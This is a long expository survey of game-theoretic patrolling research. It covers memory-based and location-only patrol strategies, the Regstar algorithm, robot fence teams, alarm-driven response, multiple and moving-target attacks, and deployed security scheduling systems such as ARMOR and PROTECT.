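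They also show how slow a location-only patrol becomes in a long corridor. The patroller tosses a coin at each middle room to decide which way to go, and turns around at the ends. In a corridor of *n* rooms, her Kemeny constant is (2*n*² − 4*n* + 9)/6, which is about 4 moves for four rooms, 28 for ten and 122 for twenty. Doubling the length of a long corridor roughly quadruples this average because she keeps returning to rooms she has just checked. She could avoid much of this backtracking by remembering which way she was walking.

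## Computing patrols with memory

Even a patroller with a perfect fixed route may need to know more than her current location to follow it. In an example from Kůr and colleagues, two targets, A and B, lie at opposite ends of a corridor, with a single point X between them. Each target is worth 1, each move takes one time unit, and an attack takes four. If the patroller walks back and forth, she returns to each end every four units and stops every attack, so the worst-case damage is 0. Scores in this section are worst-case damage unless stated otherwise. But when she reaches X, she has to remember which end she has just left.

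A location-only patroller has to choose at random at X, going to A with probability *a* and to B with probability *b* = 1 − *a*. The attacker sees where she is heading as soon as she sets off, so his best moment to attack A is when she leaves X for B. She reaches B after one unit and is back at X after two. If she then goes to A, she catches him after three units, but if she goes to B again, she can't reach A for five units, which is too late. The attack on A therefore succeeds with probability *b*, and the equivalent attack on B succeeds with probability *a*. The larger of the two is lowest when both are 1/2, so the best location-only patrol has a worst-case damage of 0.5.

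The attacker does well because he waits until she has made her choice at X. If he attacked A just as she left A, she would have two chances to go back to him, and he would succeed only a quarter of the time.

### When the current location is enough

*Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, 2012) models patrolling as a stochastic game to explain why memory does not help against one-period attacks when the game is zero-sum and both sides discount the future equally. A stochastic game moves between states, and the players' choices in each state determine their immediate payoffs and the next state. Here the states are the patroller's possible locations, plus a final state for when the attacker has struck. In each period the patroller picks her next location while the attacker decides whether to wait or attack. If he waits, neither side gains anything and the game moves to her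 new location. If he attacks, her next move determines whether he succeeds, and the game ends.

As long as the game continues, no attack is under way, so how the patroller reached a location does not affect what either side can achieve from there. This is why one number *v*(*i*) for each location was enough to describe the attacker's prospects.

One way to find these numbers is to start with a guess for each location and then solve a one-round game there. If the attacker attacks a target, he gets its value unless the patroller moves to it, and if he waits, he gets γ times the guess for her next location. The values of these one-round games become the new guesses. Each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.95 less than 1% of the original error remains after 100 repetitions. The patroller's best random choice in each one-round game depends only on where she is,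 and these choices together form an optimal patrol.

The argument fails for longer attacks because one may already be under way when the patroller chooses her next move. Suppose she arrives at X from A. The attacker may have begun attacking B two units earlier, as she left X for A, and she can stop him only by going to B now. If she has come from B, the more urgent threat is at A, so her choice at X should depend on where she has been. Adding the attack's progress to the state would not help, because she cannot see an attack at a place she is not visiting. Vorobeychik and colleagues use the same corridor to show that patrols based only on the current location can fail when attacks take several periods.

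### Players who discount the future differently

Location-only patrols can also fail against one-period attacks if the two sides have different discount factors. Take the earlier example with two targets and a worthless dead end, where the discount factor is 0.1 for the defender and 0.9 for the attacker. The defender loses only 0.01 if she guards the targets for two rounds before she leaves, but she has to count rounds to do this. A location-only patroller cannot count, so she can only keep the attacker waiting by leaving with some probability at every move.

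Vorobeychik and colleagues mistakenly conclude that a location-only patroller loses at least 0.08. Suppose she goes to each target with probability *p* and to the dead end with probability 1 − 2*p*. They show that the attacker waits only if *p* is at least 0.1, and that she then loses at least 0.1 − 0.2*p*. But this lower bound shrinks as *p* grows, so its maximum is 0.08, at *p* = 0.1. With *p* = 0.42, waiting for her to reach the dead end is worth 0.59 to the attacker and attacking immediately is worth 0.58, so he waits, and she loses only about 0.017.

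They are still right that memory can make a large difference. If the patroller guards the targets for six rounds before leaving, waiting is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53 to the attacker, which is more than the 0.5 he gets by attacking at once. Her loss falls to 0.1⁶, or one millionth. With any location-only patrol, she loses at least 100 times as much, because she has to risk leaving early to make waiting worthwhile for him.

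### How much a lack of memory costs

Basilico and colleagues proved that the best location-only patrol keeps at least half as much target value as the best patrol of any kind. An attacker takes only one target, so a patroller can lose more than half of the total value only if one target is worth more than half. In that case, she can stay at that target and lose less than half.

They also showed that no better guarantee is possible. Suppose two equally valuable targets lie at the ends of a corridor, and an attack takes just long enough for the patroller to walk to the far end and back. With memory, she keeps both targets, but without it she has to choose a direction at random at every point between them, so she keeps turning back. If she favors one direction, she leaves the other end more exposed. As the corridor gets longer, her chance of stopping an attack approaches zero, and the average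 number of targets she keeps approaches one.

The guarantee of one half therefore does little to limit the loss of interception, which can fall from certain to almost impossible. With just three points between the ends and attacks that take eight units, a location-only patroller who treats both ends alike already stops at most a quarter of attacks.

Yet on the maps that Basilico and colleagues tested, location-only patrols computed without loss kept at least 99% of the total value. This measure includes the targets that the attacker leaves alone, which makes any patrol look better. That does not explain the whole difference, because the location-only patrol on the corridor through X keeps only 75% by the same measure. On maps with 40 places and two targets, location-only patrols kept 99.7% on average. The more valuable target was worth at least half of the total, so an attack on it would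 have succeeded at most about 0.6% of the time on average.

The shape of the maps is a more likely explanation. The patroller has to pass through X in both directions, so she cannot tell from her location which way she was going. Basilico and colleagues drew their maps as grids of cells, on which she can often walk out along one row and back along another, and then her location is enough to determine which way to go next.

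Memory also helps less when attacks are short. When Vorobeychik and colleagues tested three-period attacks, basing the patrol on the guard's last three locations rather than just the last one improved it only slightly. Most of that gain came from adding the second location, and a patrol based on two locations took only about seven seconds to compute.

### Finite-memory patrols

The simplest kind of memory is a record of the patroller's last few locations, but the computation grows quickly as the record gets longer. On a site with 20 places and four exits from each, a patroller who uses her last three locations needs separate probabilities for 320 histories. If she uses her last ten, she needs them for more than five million.

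In a finite-memory patrol, the patroller instead remembers a number from a small fixed set and updates it as she moves. Her location and number together make up her state. For each state, the patrol specifies the probability of every possible next state. On the corridor she needs four states: one at A, one at B and two at X, where her number is 1 if she came from A and 2 if she came from B. At X she goes to B if her number is 1 and to A if it is 2.

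The number can hold information that the guard's recent locations don't. For example, the guard who tosses a coin to choose between the rotas A–B and C–D–E can't always work out from where she has been which location is due next in each rota. But if the number counts periods from 1 to 6 and then starts again, she can always work this out from the number.

Agmon and colleagues used a simple form of memory in 2008 by treating the direction of a robot patrolling a fence as part of its state. Kučera and Lamser introduced a general version in 2016 and called its patrols regular strategies. Their patroller used a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states, which read her route one location at a time. Its current state determined the probabilities of her next move. Kůr and colleagues report that these patrols gave better protection than patrols based on any fixed number of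 recent locations, but the automaton had to be designed by hand.

In 2018, Klaška, Kučera, Lamser and Řehák replaced the automaton with a number whose updates a computer could optimize together with the guard's moves. Their algorithm still required every move to take the same amount of time. The *Regstar* algorithm, published in 2021, removed this restriction.

A finite-memory patrol is a location-only patrol on a larger graph whose nodes are the states, so its worst-case damage is easy to compute if the attacker can see the patroller's number as well as her location. Klaška and colleagues assume he can. This assumption makes no difference if her current state and next location always determine her next number, since an attacker who knows the plan and has watched for long enough can work out the number himself. If she also updates her number at random, her real protection may be better than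 calculated.

### How close finite memory comes to the best patrol

Brázdil and colleagues proved that finite-memory patrols can come as close to the best possible result as the planner wants. Klaška and colleagues proved the same for sites with different travel times and patrollers who may overlook an attack. They later extended the result to damage that grows with time.

The proof for *Regstar* starts from an optimal patrol, whose next move may depend on the whole route so far. Two routes count as similar if they end at the same place and the moves that follow have nearly the same probabilities for at least as long as the longest attack. For any definition of "nearly," there are only finitely many types of route, so if the patroller walks for long enough, her route must become similar to an earlier part of itself.

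At that point she can forget everything she has done since the earlier point and continue as if she were still there. She then has to remember only which of a finite number of routes she is pretending to have taken. Each act of forgetting changes her move probabilities slightly, but an attack does not last long enough for these changes to add up to much. The stricter the definition of "nearly," the closer the new patrol comes to the original, and the more she has to remember.

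A planner cannot use the theorem to work out how much memory a real site needs, because the number of route types in the proof can be enormous. The theorem also does not show that finite memory can match the best patrol exactly, which Klaška and colleagues left as an open problem.

### The *Regstar* algorithm

The planner first decides how many memory values the patroller can use at each location. *Regstar* then assigns random probabilities to all possible moves between states and improves them step by step.

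The algorithm evaluates a patrol by computing how well the patrol protects each target against an attack that begins as the patroller starts any given move. *Regstar* groups routes that start in the same state and take the same time to reach the target, because checking every route separately would take far too long. Three choices at each of 20 moves produce about 3.5 billion routes. With grouping, 30 states and attacks that last 100 time units produce only about 3,000 combinations of state and time.

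The search works backward from the target. For target A on the corridor, it first finds that a patroller at X reaches A one unit later with probability *a*. A patroller at B always goes to X next, so she reaches A two units later with the same probability. If she has only just left X for B, she needs one more unit to get to B, so she reaches A after three units with probability *a*. A single backward search gives these probabilities for every move she might be making when the attack begins.

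The same search computes the gradient, a list of how much the result would change if each probability changed slightly. *Regstar* uses this list to adjust the probabilities to improve protection against the worst attack. It also accounts for attacks that are almost as bad, since guarding against only the worst one could make another worse.

After an adjustment, some probabilities for a state may be negative or above 1, or they may no longer add up to 1. *Regstar* replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1, then divides each result by the sum of the results. For instance, 0.6, 0.5 and −0.1 become 0.545, 0.455 and 0. The algorithm then evaluates the patrol again and keeps adjusting it until the improvement is very small. Because this search can get stuck at a mediocre patrol, *Regstar* runs it from many random starting points and keeps the best result.

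Klaška and colleagues compared *Regstar* with the 2018 algorithm on ten targets placed at random on grids from 4 × 4 to 9 × 9. *Regstar* completed 50 runs in about 100 to 200 seconds on every grid. The older algorithm reached the time limit of 1,600 seconds on some of the 7 × 7 grids and all of the 9 × 9 grids. When both finished, they produced about equally good patrols.

Memory helped most clearly in the building with ten offices, where attacks last just long enough to make a perfect fixed route possible. Klaška and colleagues made 500 runs for each amount of memory. The last column gives the average time per run divided by the share of runs that found a perfect patrol.

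| Memory values per location | Best interception probability | Runs that found a perfect patrol | Average time per run | Computing time per perfect patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.05 seconds | – |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 seconds | – |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0 | 9 seconds | – |
| 4 | 1 | 1.2% | 20 seconds | 28 minutes |
| 5 | 1 | 5.0% | 37 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 6 | 1 | 12.2% | 73 seconds | 10 minutes |
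| 7 | 1 | 11.8% | 107 seconds | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 1 | 8.6% | 119 seconds | 23 minutes |

The best location-only patrol stopped about a third of attacks. As on the corridor through X, the patroller keeps returning to the same points and may need to leave by a different exit each time. Some points have four exits, and four memory values are enough for a perfect patrol. A few extra values make a perfect patrol easier to find, but with too many, each run takes longer and the chance of success falls again.

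The search can miss good patrols in the harder versions, in which the patroller overlooks one attack in ten on each visit. In a building with three floors, memory increased the protected share of an office's value from 29% to 56%, but the best patrol found with seven memory values protected 53%, compared with 55% for six. A patroller with seven values can do everything that one with six can, so the search must have missed better patrols. With eight values, only two of the 200 runs came within 10% of the best result, and a run took about 25 minutes on average.

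Memory helped less in the network of 18 cash machines in Montreal. Four memory values per machine increased the protected value by about a quarter compared with a location-only patrol, and most of this gain came from adding the second value. The average time per run rose from five seconds to 21 minutes. Klaška and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the network's many connections, which let a patroller go directly from any machine to any other instead of being confined to a corridor.

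### Finding out where memory is missing

In the *Regstar* tests, every location had the same number of memory values. This wastes computing time on locations where the patroller needs no memory, and the planner still has to guess the number. Kůr and colleagues developed a method that starts with a location-only patrol and adds memory where the search has stalled.

They write the probabilities with the softmax function, which turns any set of numbers into positive probabilities that add up to 1. On the corridor, let *x* be the number for going from X to A, and *y* the number for going to B. Then

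*a* = e^*x* / (e^*x* + e^*y*), and *b* = e^*y* / (e^*x* + e^*y*).

Increasing *x* makes her more likely to go to A, and increasing *y* makes her more likely to go to B. An attack on A as she leaves for B does an expected damage of *b*, which changes at a rate of −*ab* as *x* increases and *ab* as *y* increases. For an attack on B as she leaves for A, the signs are reversed. The best location-only patrol has *a* = *b* = 1/2, which gives these rates:

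| Attack | Effect of increasing *x* | Effect of increasing *y* |
|---|---|---|
| On A, as she leaves X for B | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| On B, as she leaves X for A | +1/4 | −1/4 |

Both attacks cause 0.5 damage, and any change that reduces the damage from one increases the damage from the other by the same amount. The search therefore cannot improve the patrol, even though a much better one exists. Defending against the two attacks requires opposite choices at X, which suggests that the patroller should be able to behave in two ways there.

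The method uses only the signs. The attacks have the sign patterns (−, +) and (+, −) at X, so X gets two memory values. A and B each allow only one move, so one value is enough there. The optimizer then starts again from random probabilities and can find the perfect patrol, in which the guard remembers the last end visited.

In general, the method uses every attack that does at least 75% as much damage as the worst one. It counts the different sign patterns in each state and gives that state as many copies in the next round. For example, on the star with three targets and six-unit attacks, the central hall has three patterns, one for each target, and a perfect route needs exactly three memory values there.

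One round of adding memory may not be enough. In the version of the star where attacks take 4, 8 and 8 units, a perfect route needs four memory values at the hall and two at the first target. That target initially has only one exit, so it gets no extra memory in the first round. Once the hall has several memory values, the patroller leaving the target can choose which one to arrive with, and the best choice may depend on the attack. The method therefore alternates between improving the probabilities and adding memory until the patrol stops getting better. If adding memory would exceed a limit on the number of states, the method keeps only the patterns whose attacks do the most damage in total.

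Kůr and colleagues tested the method on more than 50 graphs, with all three ways of counting damage. They made 200 runs for each graph and choice of memory, stopped each run after 180 seconds, and limited their method to 300 states. They compared the method with giving every location the same amount of memory and with a hand-made rule that gives each location as many memory values as it has exits. The rule provides exactly enough memory when the best route uses every connection once in each direction.

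| Test site | Same memory everywhere | One value per exit | Automatic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices on two floors | No perfect patrol found | Perfect patrol found | Perfect patrol found |
| Star with four targets | Worse than automatic | Not enough memory | Consistently perfect |
| Random terrain, 33 places | More memory did not help | Too many states, poor patrols | Good patrols with little memory |
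| Airport with 19 halls | As good as the rule with four values | Best | Worse than the rule |

On the two-floor building, four memory values at every place would have been enough for a perfect patrol, but the search did not find one in time. The hand-made rule had an advantage there and at the airport, because the best known patrol visits everything in one round trip along the connections. A planner cannot always rely on the rule, however. On the star, the perfect patrol returns to one target several times per round, so it needs more memory values than there are exits. On the terrain, many places have several exits, but the patroller gains little from memory.

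The airport has 58 places, including 38 gates where damage grows with time. Kůr and colleagues attribute the automatic method's poor result to the lack of an upper limit on this damage. The method starts with a location-only patroller, who may take a very long time to return to a gate, and the optimizer improves her patrol only slowly. Kůr and colleagues suggest using a measure of damage that has an upper limit, but have not tested this.

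They also tried keeping the old probabilities when they added memory, instead of starting again from random ones. This generally made little difference, but on a larger star with five targets it was the only approach that found a perfect patrol. The automatic method's result can therefore still depend on where the search starts.

### Learning a patrol by trial and error

All these methods need a complete description of the site. If the map is unknown in advance, Kůr and colleagues treat patrolling as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program improves through trial and error. A model-free method such as Q-learning estimates how much reward each move will eventually bring in each situation, and updates the estimate after trying the move. A model-based method also learns how the environment responds, and uses that to simulate moves it has not tried.

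Kůr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning had largely succeeded for patrols of limited length in unknown environments, such as wildlife patrols. For endless patrols of known sites, researchers mostly use gradient methods like those above. One reason, according to Klaška and colleagues, is that the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the patrol's length, which makes learning harder.

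Learning the attacker's behavior is harder than learning the map. A patroller can find a locked door on her first round, but real attacks may be too rare to learn from. A program therefore has to train against simulated attackers, and what it learns depends on how they behave. If the simulated attacker always targets room A, the program will learn to keep the guard there, and a real attacker can then attack room B without risk.

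Training the attacker as well can expose such weaknesses. For example, the simulated attacker in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* learns from the patrol it is watching. But the patrol may still have a weakness that this attacker fails to find. When the map is known and the learned patrol has a manageable number of states, a planner can compute the worst possible attack directly, as *Regstar* does. This may be impractical if a large neural network chooses each move from the whole route so far.

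## Several patrollers, alarms and more than one attack

A team of guards has to coordinate, because two guards who drift close together protect little more than one does. Adding a second guard therefore does not automatically halve the gaps between visits. Scores are interception probabilities unless stated otherwise, and the attacker sees every move.

### Robots that turn together

At each step, the fence robots of Agmon and colleagues either all keep going, with probability *p*, or all turn around, which takes one step. To see how to find the best *p*, suppose a small fence has three segments between one robot and the next, all the robots face right, and a break-in takes two steps.

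A robot reaches the first segment ahead of it on its next step with probability *p*, and the second after two steps with probability *p*². The third segment is too far ahead, but it lies just behind the next robot, which turns around and reaches it with probability (1 − *p*)*p*.

| *p* | First segment | Second segment | Third segment | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
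| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The weakest segment does best when *p*² = (1 − *p*)*p*, which gives *p* = 1/2.

On a longer fence, a robot can reach a segment in too many ways to list, so Agmon and colleagues use a table of one-step probabilities. It has two rows for each segment, one for each direction a robot might face, and a final row for "intruder found," a state the robot never leaves. Raising this table to the power *t* gives the chance of finding an intruder within *t* steps at every segment, as a formula in *p*. If each formula is plotted as a curve, the best *p* lies either where two curves cross or at the peak of the lowest one, so the algorithm checks only those points. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of segments per robot, so a fence twice as long with twice as many robots takes no longer to solve.

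On the 12-segment fence described earlier, where a break-in takes 11 steps, Agmon and colleagues have the robots turn with probability 0.18. Two segments are then equally weak, at 0.43: the twelfth, just behind the next robot, and the tenth. Turning less often would weaken the twelfth, while turning more often would weaken the tenth, because its protection depends partly on a robot moving straight towards it for ten steps.

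Random turning helps on this fence only when a break-in takes 7 to 11 steps. An intruder who needs fewer steps can always find a segment that no robot can reach in time, and robots that never turn catch every intruder who needs more.

Agmon and colleagues proved that robots following this kind of rule should be evenly spaced and turn together. A robot must pass through nearer segments to reach farther ones, so its chance of arriving in time falls with distance. The length of the fence is fixed, so moving two robots closer together widens a gap somewhere else, and the attacker will choose the widest gap. If the robots turned independently, two neighbors would sometimes move away from each other, widening the gap between them by two segments with every step. An attacker could wait until neither robot could reach part of the gap in time. The proof does not rule out a better patrol by robots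 that remember more than their direction.

### When the robots are less than perfect

A central controller or reliable radio contact can keep the robots turning together. Agmon and colleagues suggest that the robots could instead all start the same random number generator from the same seed. This needs no messages, but anyone who copies the seed can predict every future turn.

They leave coordination failures to future work, but a breakdown could be serious in their model. If one robot stops working on the 12-segment fence, the gap around it grows to 25 segments, and neither neighbor can reach the middle four during an 11-step break-in. In a team of four, the other three robots could bring every segment back within reach by spacing themselves evenly again.

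Robots that sometimes overlook an intruder should still be evenly spaced and turn together. A second pass over a segment can catch an intruder the robot missed on the first, so the table has to count later visits as well as the first. On the three-segment fence, a robot that notices 80% of intruders should still turn half the time, and the weakest segment's detection probability falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

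Seeing farther helps much more than choosing a better *p*. If each robot could also see one segment ahead, robots that never turned would catch every intruder on both of these fences. On the longer fence, that raises the worst-case probability of catching an intruder from 0.43 to 1.

The best probabilities also depend on how a robot moves. A robot on rails can reverse without turning around, so Agmon and colleagues let it choose between left and right at each step. When the spacing is 16 and a break-in takes 12 steps, the robot should go right with probability 0.707 and left with probability 0.293. Equal probabilities would keep it close to where it started and leave the middle of the gap exposed.

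An open fence is harder to guard than a closed one because each robot has to go back and forth along its own section. With four robots and 100 segments, the longest gap between visits is 25 steps on a closed fence and at best 48 on an open one. The robots' chances of catching an intruder also depend on how close they are to the ends of their sections, so Agmon and colleagues compute a separate *p* for each position. They compute each value as if the robot would use it throughout the attack, although the robot switches to another value when it moves, so the resulting patrol may not be the best.

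### Teams on other sites

A fence team moves as a unit, so one robot's position determines all the others. Patrollers on a general graph can be anywhere, so Vorobeychik and colleagues treat the set of places they occupy as a single joint position. Three identical patrollers on a site with 20 places have 1,140 joint positions, and a location-only patrol needs a list of move probabilities for each. The planner must also check which joint moves are possible, by matching each patroller's current place to a different place she can reach in one move. The methods for one patroller still work in principle, but the programs soon become too large.

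The simplest way around this is to give each patroller her own part of the site, but how well that works depends on the layout. Suppose two guards protect eight rooms in a ring, and an attack takes four periods. If both walk clockwise, four rooms apart, a guard enters each room every four periods, so they stop every attack. If each guard instead walks back and forth through four rooms, she returns to each end room only every six periods, and an attacker who strikes there as she leaves always succeeds.

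Splitting is better if the ring consists of two distant pairs of rooms. Suppose the rooms in a pair are one move apart and the pairs are ten moves apart. Two guards who share the full 22-move circuit visit each room every 11 periods, but a guard who stays with one pair visits each of its rooms every two periods.

Agmon and colleagues review research with mixed findings. Chevaleyre proved in 2004 that patrollers generally visit each place considerably more often when they all share one cycle than when they split the site between them. In 2008, Sak, Wainer and Goldenstein simulated several random patrols against three kinds of attacker and found that no method was best on every graph.

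Much of this work measures idleness, the time a place goes unvisited. Idleness is a poor guide to security, as the steady fence patrol shows. More recent work, such as *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, also tests teams against simulated attackers.

### Waiting for an alarm

With an alarm, the patroller no longer has to discover the attack herself. If the alarm also identifies the target, she can wait in a good position and go straight to the target when it is attacked. Many alarms are less precise. For example, a drone may spot a poacher's truck in a reserve without showing where it is going. *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* studies a single patroller who learns that an attack has begun but may not know where.

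Suppose three equally valuable rooms open onto a hall, and an attack takes three periods. A guard waiting in the hall can enter one room in the first period after the alarm and another in the third. If the alarm doesn't indicate which room is under attack, she should pick two of the three rooms at random, which stops two thirds of attacks. If she waits in one of the rooms, she can check that room and only one other, so an attack on at least one of the other two succeeds at least half the time.

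| What the guard learns | Attacks she can stop |
|---|---|
| Nothing | At most 1/2 |
| An attack has begun | 2/3 |
| An attack has begun, and one room is safe | All |
| The room under attack | All |

Without an alarm, the attacker can wait until the patroller is in one room and then attack whichever of the other two she is less likely to enter. She can reach only one of them in three periods, so she stops him at most half the time.

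In general, each target sets off each possible signal with a known probability, and the patroller prepares a random choice of routes for every signal. A route counts as covering a target if she gets there before an attack on it would be complete. The expected damage from an attack on τ is

α(τ) × (sum over all signals *s* of P(*s* | τ) × P(her route after *s* misses τ)),

where α(τ) is the target's value and P(*s* | τ) is the probability that an attack on τ sets off signal *s*. The planner chooses the route probabilities that minimize the largest of these damages. This is a linear program, unlike the programs for ordinary patrols, because the attacker has already committed himself when she chooses her route.

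Listing the routes is the difficult part. Deciding whether the patroller can reach all the targets in time is NP-hard, even on a tree. A line or a ring is much easier, because the targets she covers form a single stretch and the planner needs to consider only its two ends. The exact method became impractical beyond about 16 targets in deliberately hard test cases on general graphs. A faster method that might miss some routes achieved more than 80% of the best result on average.

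If the alarm never fails, the patroller should compute how well she could respond from each place and wait at the best one instead of patrolling. Leaving it would only help an attacker who can see her, because he could wait until she was in a worse position.

Waiting in the hall can remain the best strategy even if the alarm misses some attacks. If it misses a fraction *m* of them at random, the guard in the hall stops at least (1 − *m*) × 2/3 of attacks. Any patrol that takes her into a room stops at most 1/2, so staying in the hall is better as long as *m* is below 1/4. The paper gives an example in which waiting is best even when the alarm misses half of all attacks. But the average failure rate can be misleading. If the sensor in one room is broken and the attacker knows it, a guard who never leaves the hall gives that room no protection.

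### How many guards, and how closely they must coordinate

Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2016) extend this model to several patrollers in *Multi-resource defensive strategies for patrolling games with alarm systems*. They first look for the smallest team that has some chance of stopping an attack on any target. Each target must therefore have at least one patroller close enough to arrive in time.

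Ten rooms in a row with two-period attacks need at least two guards, placed in rooms 3 and 8. If the alarm does not show where the attack is, each guard has to choose between going left and going right, so an attack on an end room succeeds half the time. Four guards could stop every attack, because each could start at one end of a group of at most three rooms and check them all.

Finding the smallest team is hard on general graphs. On a tree, a simple method finds it quickly by starting at the tips, working inward, and adding a guard only when waiting longer would leave some target out of reach. For other graphs, Basilico and colleagues solved cases with up to 500 places exactly, and a faster approximate method was off by less than 5% on average.

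Once the guards are in position, they must coordinate their response to an alarm. Suppose two guards are waiting together near three rooms when an alarm goes off that does not show where the attack is, and each guard has time to reach only one room.

| How the guards plan | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Plan together and choose rooms jointly | 0.667 |
| Plan together but choose rooms separately | 0.618 |
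| Plan separately | 0.556 |

Two guards with radios can pick two different rooms out of three at random. Without radios, they can still agree in advance that the first guard will go to room 1 with probability 0.618 and the second to room 2 with the same probability. Each will otherwise go to room 3, so they both end up there about 15% of the time. Guards who know nothing about each other choose each of the three rooms with equal probability, and they choose the same room a third of the time.

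Basilico and colleagues found a similar pattern on simulated city maps with 20 to 120 targets. Patrollers who planned together but could not communicate during the response did almost as well as those who could. Those who planned separately did clearly worse, especially on the largest maps. Separate planning is good enough if no two patrollers can reach the same target in time, because they then have nothing to coordinate.

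The large number of joint routes is also less of a computational problem than it might seem. The program starts with one joint route and repeatedly adds the one that would help most against the attacker's current best plan. A best response never needs more joint routes than there are targets. In the tests, computing the response usually took less than 20 seconds, and most of the total time went into finding the individual routes.

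### Several attacks at once or in succession

If patrollers only have to report intruders, a second attack changes little. Agmon and colleagues point out that their robots can report one break-in and keep patrolling. But a guard who must respond in person may have to abandon one target to save another.

De Nittis and Gatti (2018), in *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets*, give a single patroller an alarm that always identifies the target under attack, but let the attacker send several people. They assume that an attack ends if the patroller reaches the target in time, which is generous for one of their motivating cases, the Paris attacks of November 2015.

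If all the attacks begin together, the patroller only has to choose the order in which to visit the targets. The attacker can do more damage by spacing the attacks out. Suppose two targets are four moves apart and each attack takes four periods. A patroller waiting at one target can stop two simultaneous attacks, because she stops the one beside her at once and reaches the other just in time. But if the attacker first strikes only the far target, she has to leave immediately to save it. He then strikes the target she has just left, and she can no longer save both.

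The threat of a second attack can also make the shortest path a mistake. In another example from De Nittis and Gatti, an attack on the first target takes five periods, and the patroller can reach it by a path of three moves or one of four. If she takes the shorter path and a second attack comes along the way, she will lose one of the targets. If she takes the longer path, she still arrives in time and can save both targets whenever the second attack comes.

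The algorithm for two attacks therefore builds her path step by step. For each place and time, it calculates her loss if the worst possible second attack began then, and it keeps the path on which the largest of these losses is smallest. The running time grows with the fifth power of the number of places. It remains polynomial for any fixed number of attackers, but the power rises so steeply with each added attacker that the method is practical only for a few. If the number of attackers is part of the input, even the version with simultaneous attacks is NP-hard.

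The patroller also has to guess how many attackers there are, and a wrong guess in either direction can increase her losses. If she expects too few, she may use up her time on a decoy, and if she expects too many, she may ignore real attacks while waiting for a more serious one that never comes. When there are two attackers and no target is worth more than 1, expecting one or three attackers can increase her loss by up to 1 compared with a correct guess, and expecting four or more can increase it by up to 2.

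### Targets that move

Some targets move, such as a ship crossing pirate waters. Bošanský and colleagues study a patroller who protects targets that follow a fixed timetable known to both sides. To stop an attack, she has to meet the target at its current position.

The guard's best move now depends on the time as well as her location. Suppose a ship spends two periods at berth A, then two at berth B, and so on, and an attack takes one period. A guard with a timetable can move whenever the ship does and stop every attack. A guard who chooses her moves by location alone does not know, when she is beside the ship, whether it is about to leave. She can do no better than toss a coin to decide whether to stay or move, so she stops at most half of the attacks.

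The calculation for moving targets is the same as for fixed ones, except that the patroller has to reach the place where the target will be next. The program also needs a separate set of move probabilities for every period of the timetable, which makes it much larger. Bošanský and colleagues tested it with two moving targets and a patroller who moved twice as fast as the targets.

| Site | Attack duration | Ignoring the time | Using the time | Computing time |
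|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 8 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 7 seconds, 59 minutes |
| 4 × 4 grid | 9 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 31 seconds, 3.9 hours |
| Grid with holes, 13 places | 9 | 0.26 | 1 | 14 seconds, 2.7 hours |

They explain the frequent result of 0.50 by saying that the patroller often has to choose one of the two targets at random.

The search also depends heavily on where it starts. The solver usually stopped at a poor result when it started from random patrols, but did much better when it started from the best patrol that did not depend on the time. None of these tests included delays, and a ship that runs late could leave the patroller waiting in the wrong place.

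## Game-theoretic patrols in the field

In August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling road checkpoints with software based on game theory. Similar systems followed for US air marshals, the Coast Guard, the Los Angeles Metro and wildlife rangers. All of them came from Milind Tambe's research group, then at the University of Southern California, which also took part in most of the evaluations. The evidence for several of these systems is indirect because terrorist attacks are too rare for a count of them to show whether a system works, but fare dodging and poaching are common enough for officers and rangers to count what they find.

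### What the systems schedule

The airport system, ARMOR, chooses which inbound roads get a checkpoint and which terminals get a dog team. The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* reports six inbound roads. With three dog teams, ARMOR might choose terminals 1, 3 and 6 one day and 2, 4 and 6 another. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) allows for several types of attacker, such as terrorists and drug smugglers. Each type knows how likely each road or terminal is to have a guard, but not where the guards are that day. The model leaves out the guards' movements, so it is a static security game, not a patrolling game. The same is true of IRIS, which assigns air marshals to international flights.

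PROTECT plans boat patrols for the Coast Guard. Its developers first treated every target in Boston harbor as a separate stop, but this would have required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, and the Coast Guard thought such detailed orders would micromanage the crews. The developers therefore grouped the targets into nine areas (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012, *PROTECT*). A patrol starts and ends at the base, and the crew carries out a longer or shorter activity in each area it visits.

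To save computing time, PROTECT treats two patrols as the same if they include the same areas and activities in a different order. For 90-minute patrols, this reduces the memory needed from 540 MB to 20 MB. The software later picks one of the possible orders at random. The order makes no difference to an attacker who cannot see the boat, but PROTECT does not account for what an attacker could learn by watching the boat from the shore.

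The Metro has no ticket gates, so officers check fares on trains and in stations. The opponents are passengers, who know how often officers check tickets on their usual trip but not where the officers are today. If a ticket costs $1.50 and the fine is $100, a passenger who cares only about money buys a ticket when the chance of a check is at least 1.5%. *TRUSTS* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) simplifies the patrols to make them easier for officers to carry out.

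Two other systems plan patrols for the Metro, one against terrorism and the other against crime. In the first, teams move through the stations, and the attacker studies their plan before choosing a target. In the second, officers follow a location-only patrol while a criminal wanders from station to station, looking for opportunities and updating his beliefs about the patrol from what he sees.

| System | Are the guards' movements modeled? | What the attacker knows |
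|---|---|---|
| Airport checkpoints and dog teams | No | How likely each place is to have a guard |
| Air marshals | No | How likely each flight is to have a marshal |
| Coast Guard boats | Yes, but not the order of visits | How well protected each target is on average |
| Metro fare checks | Yes, with the train timetable | How often officers check his trip |
| Metro counter-terrorism | Yes | How well protected each station is on average |
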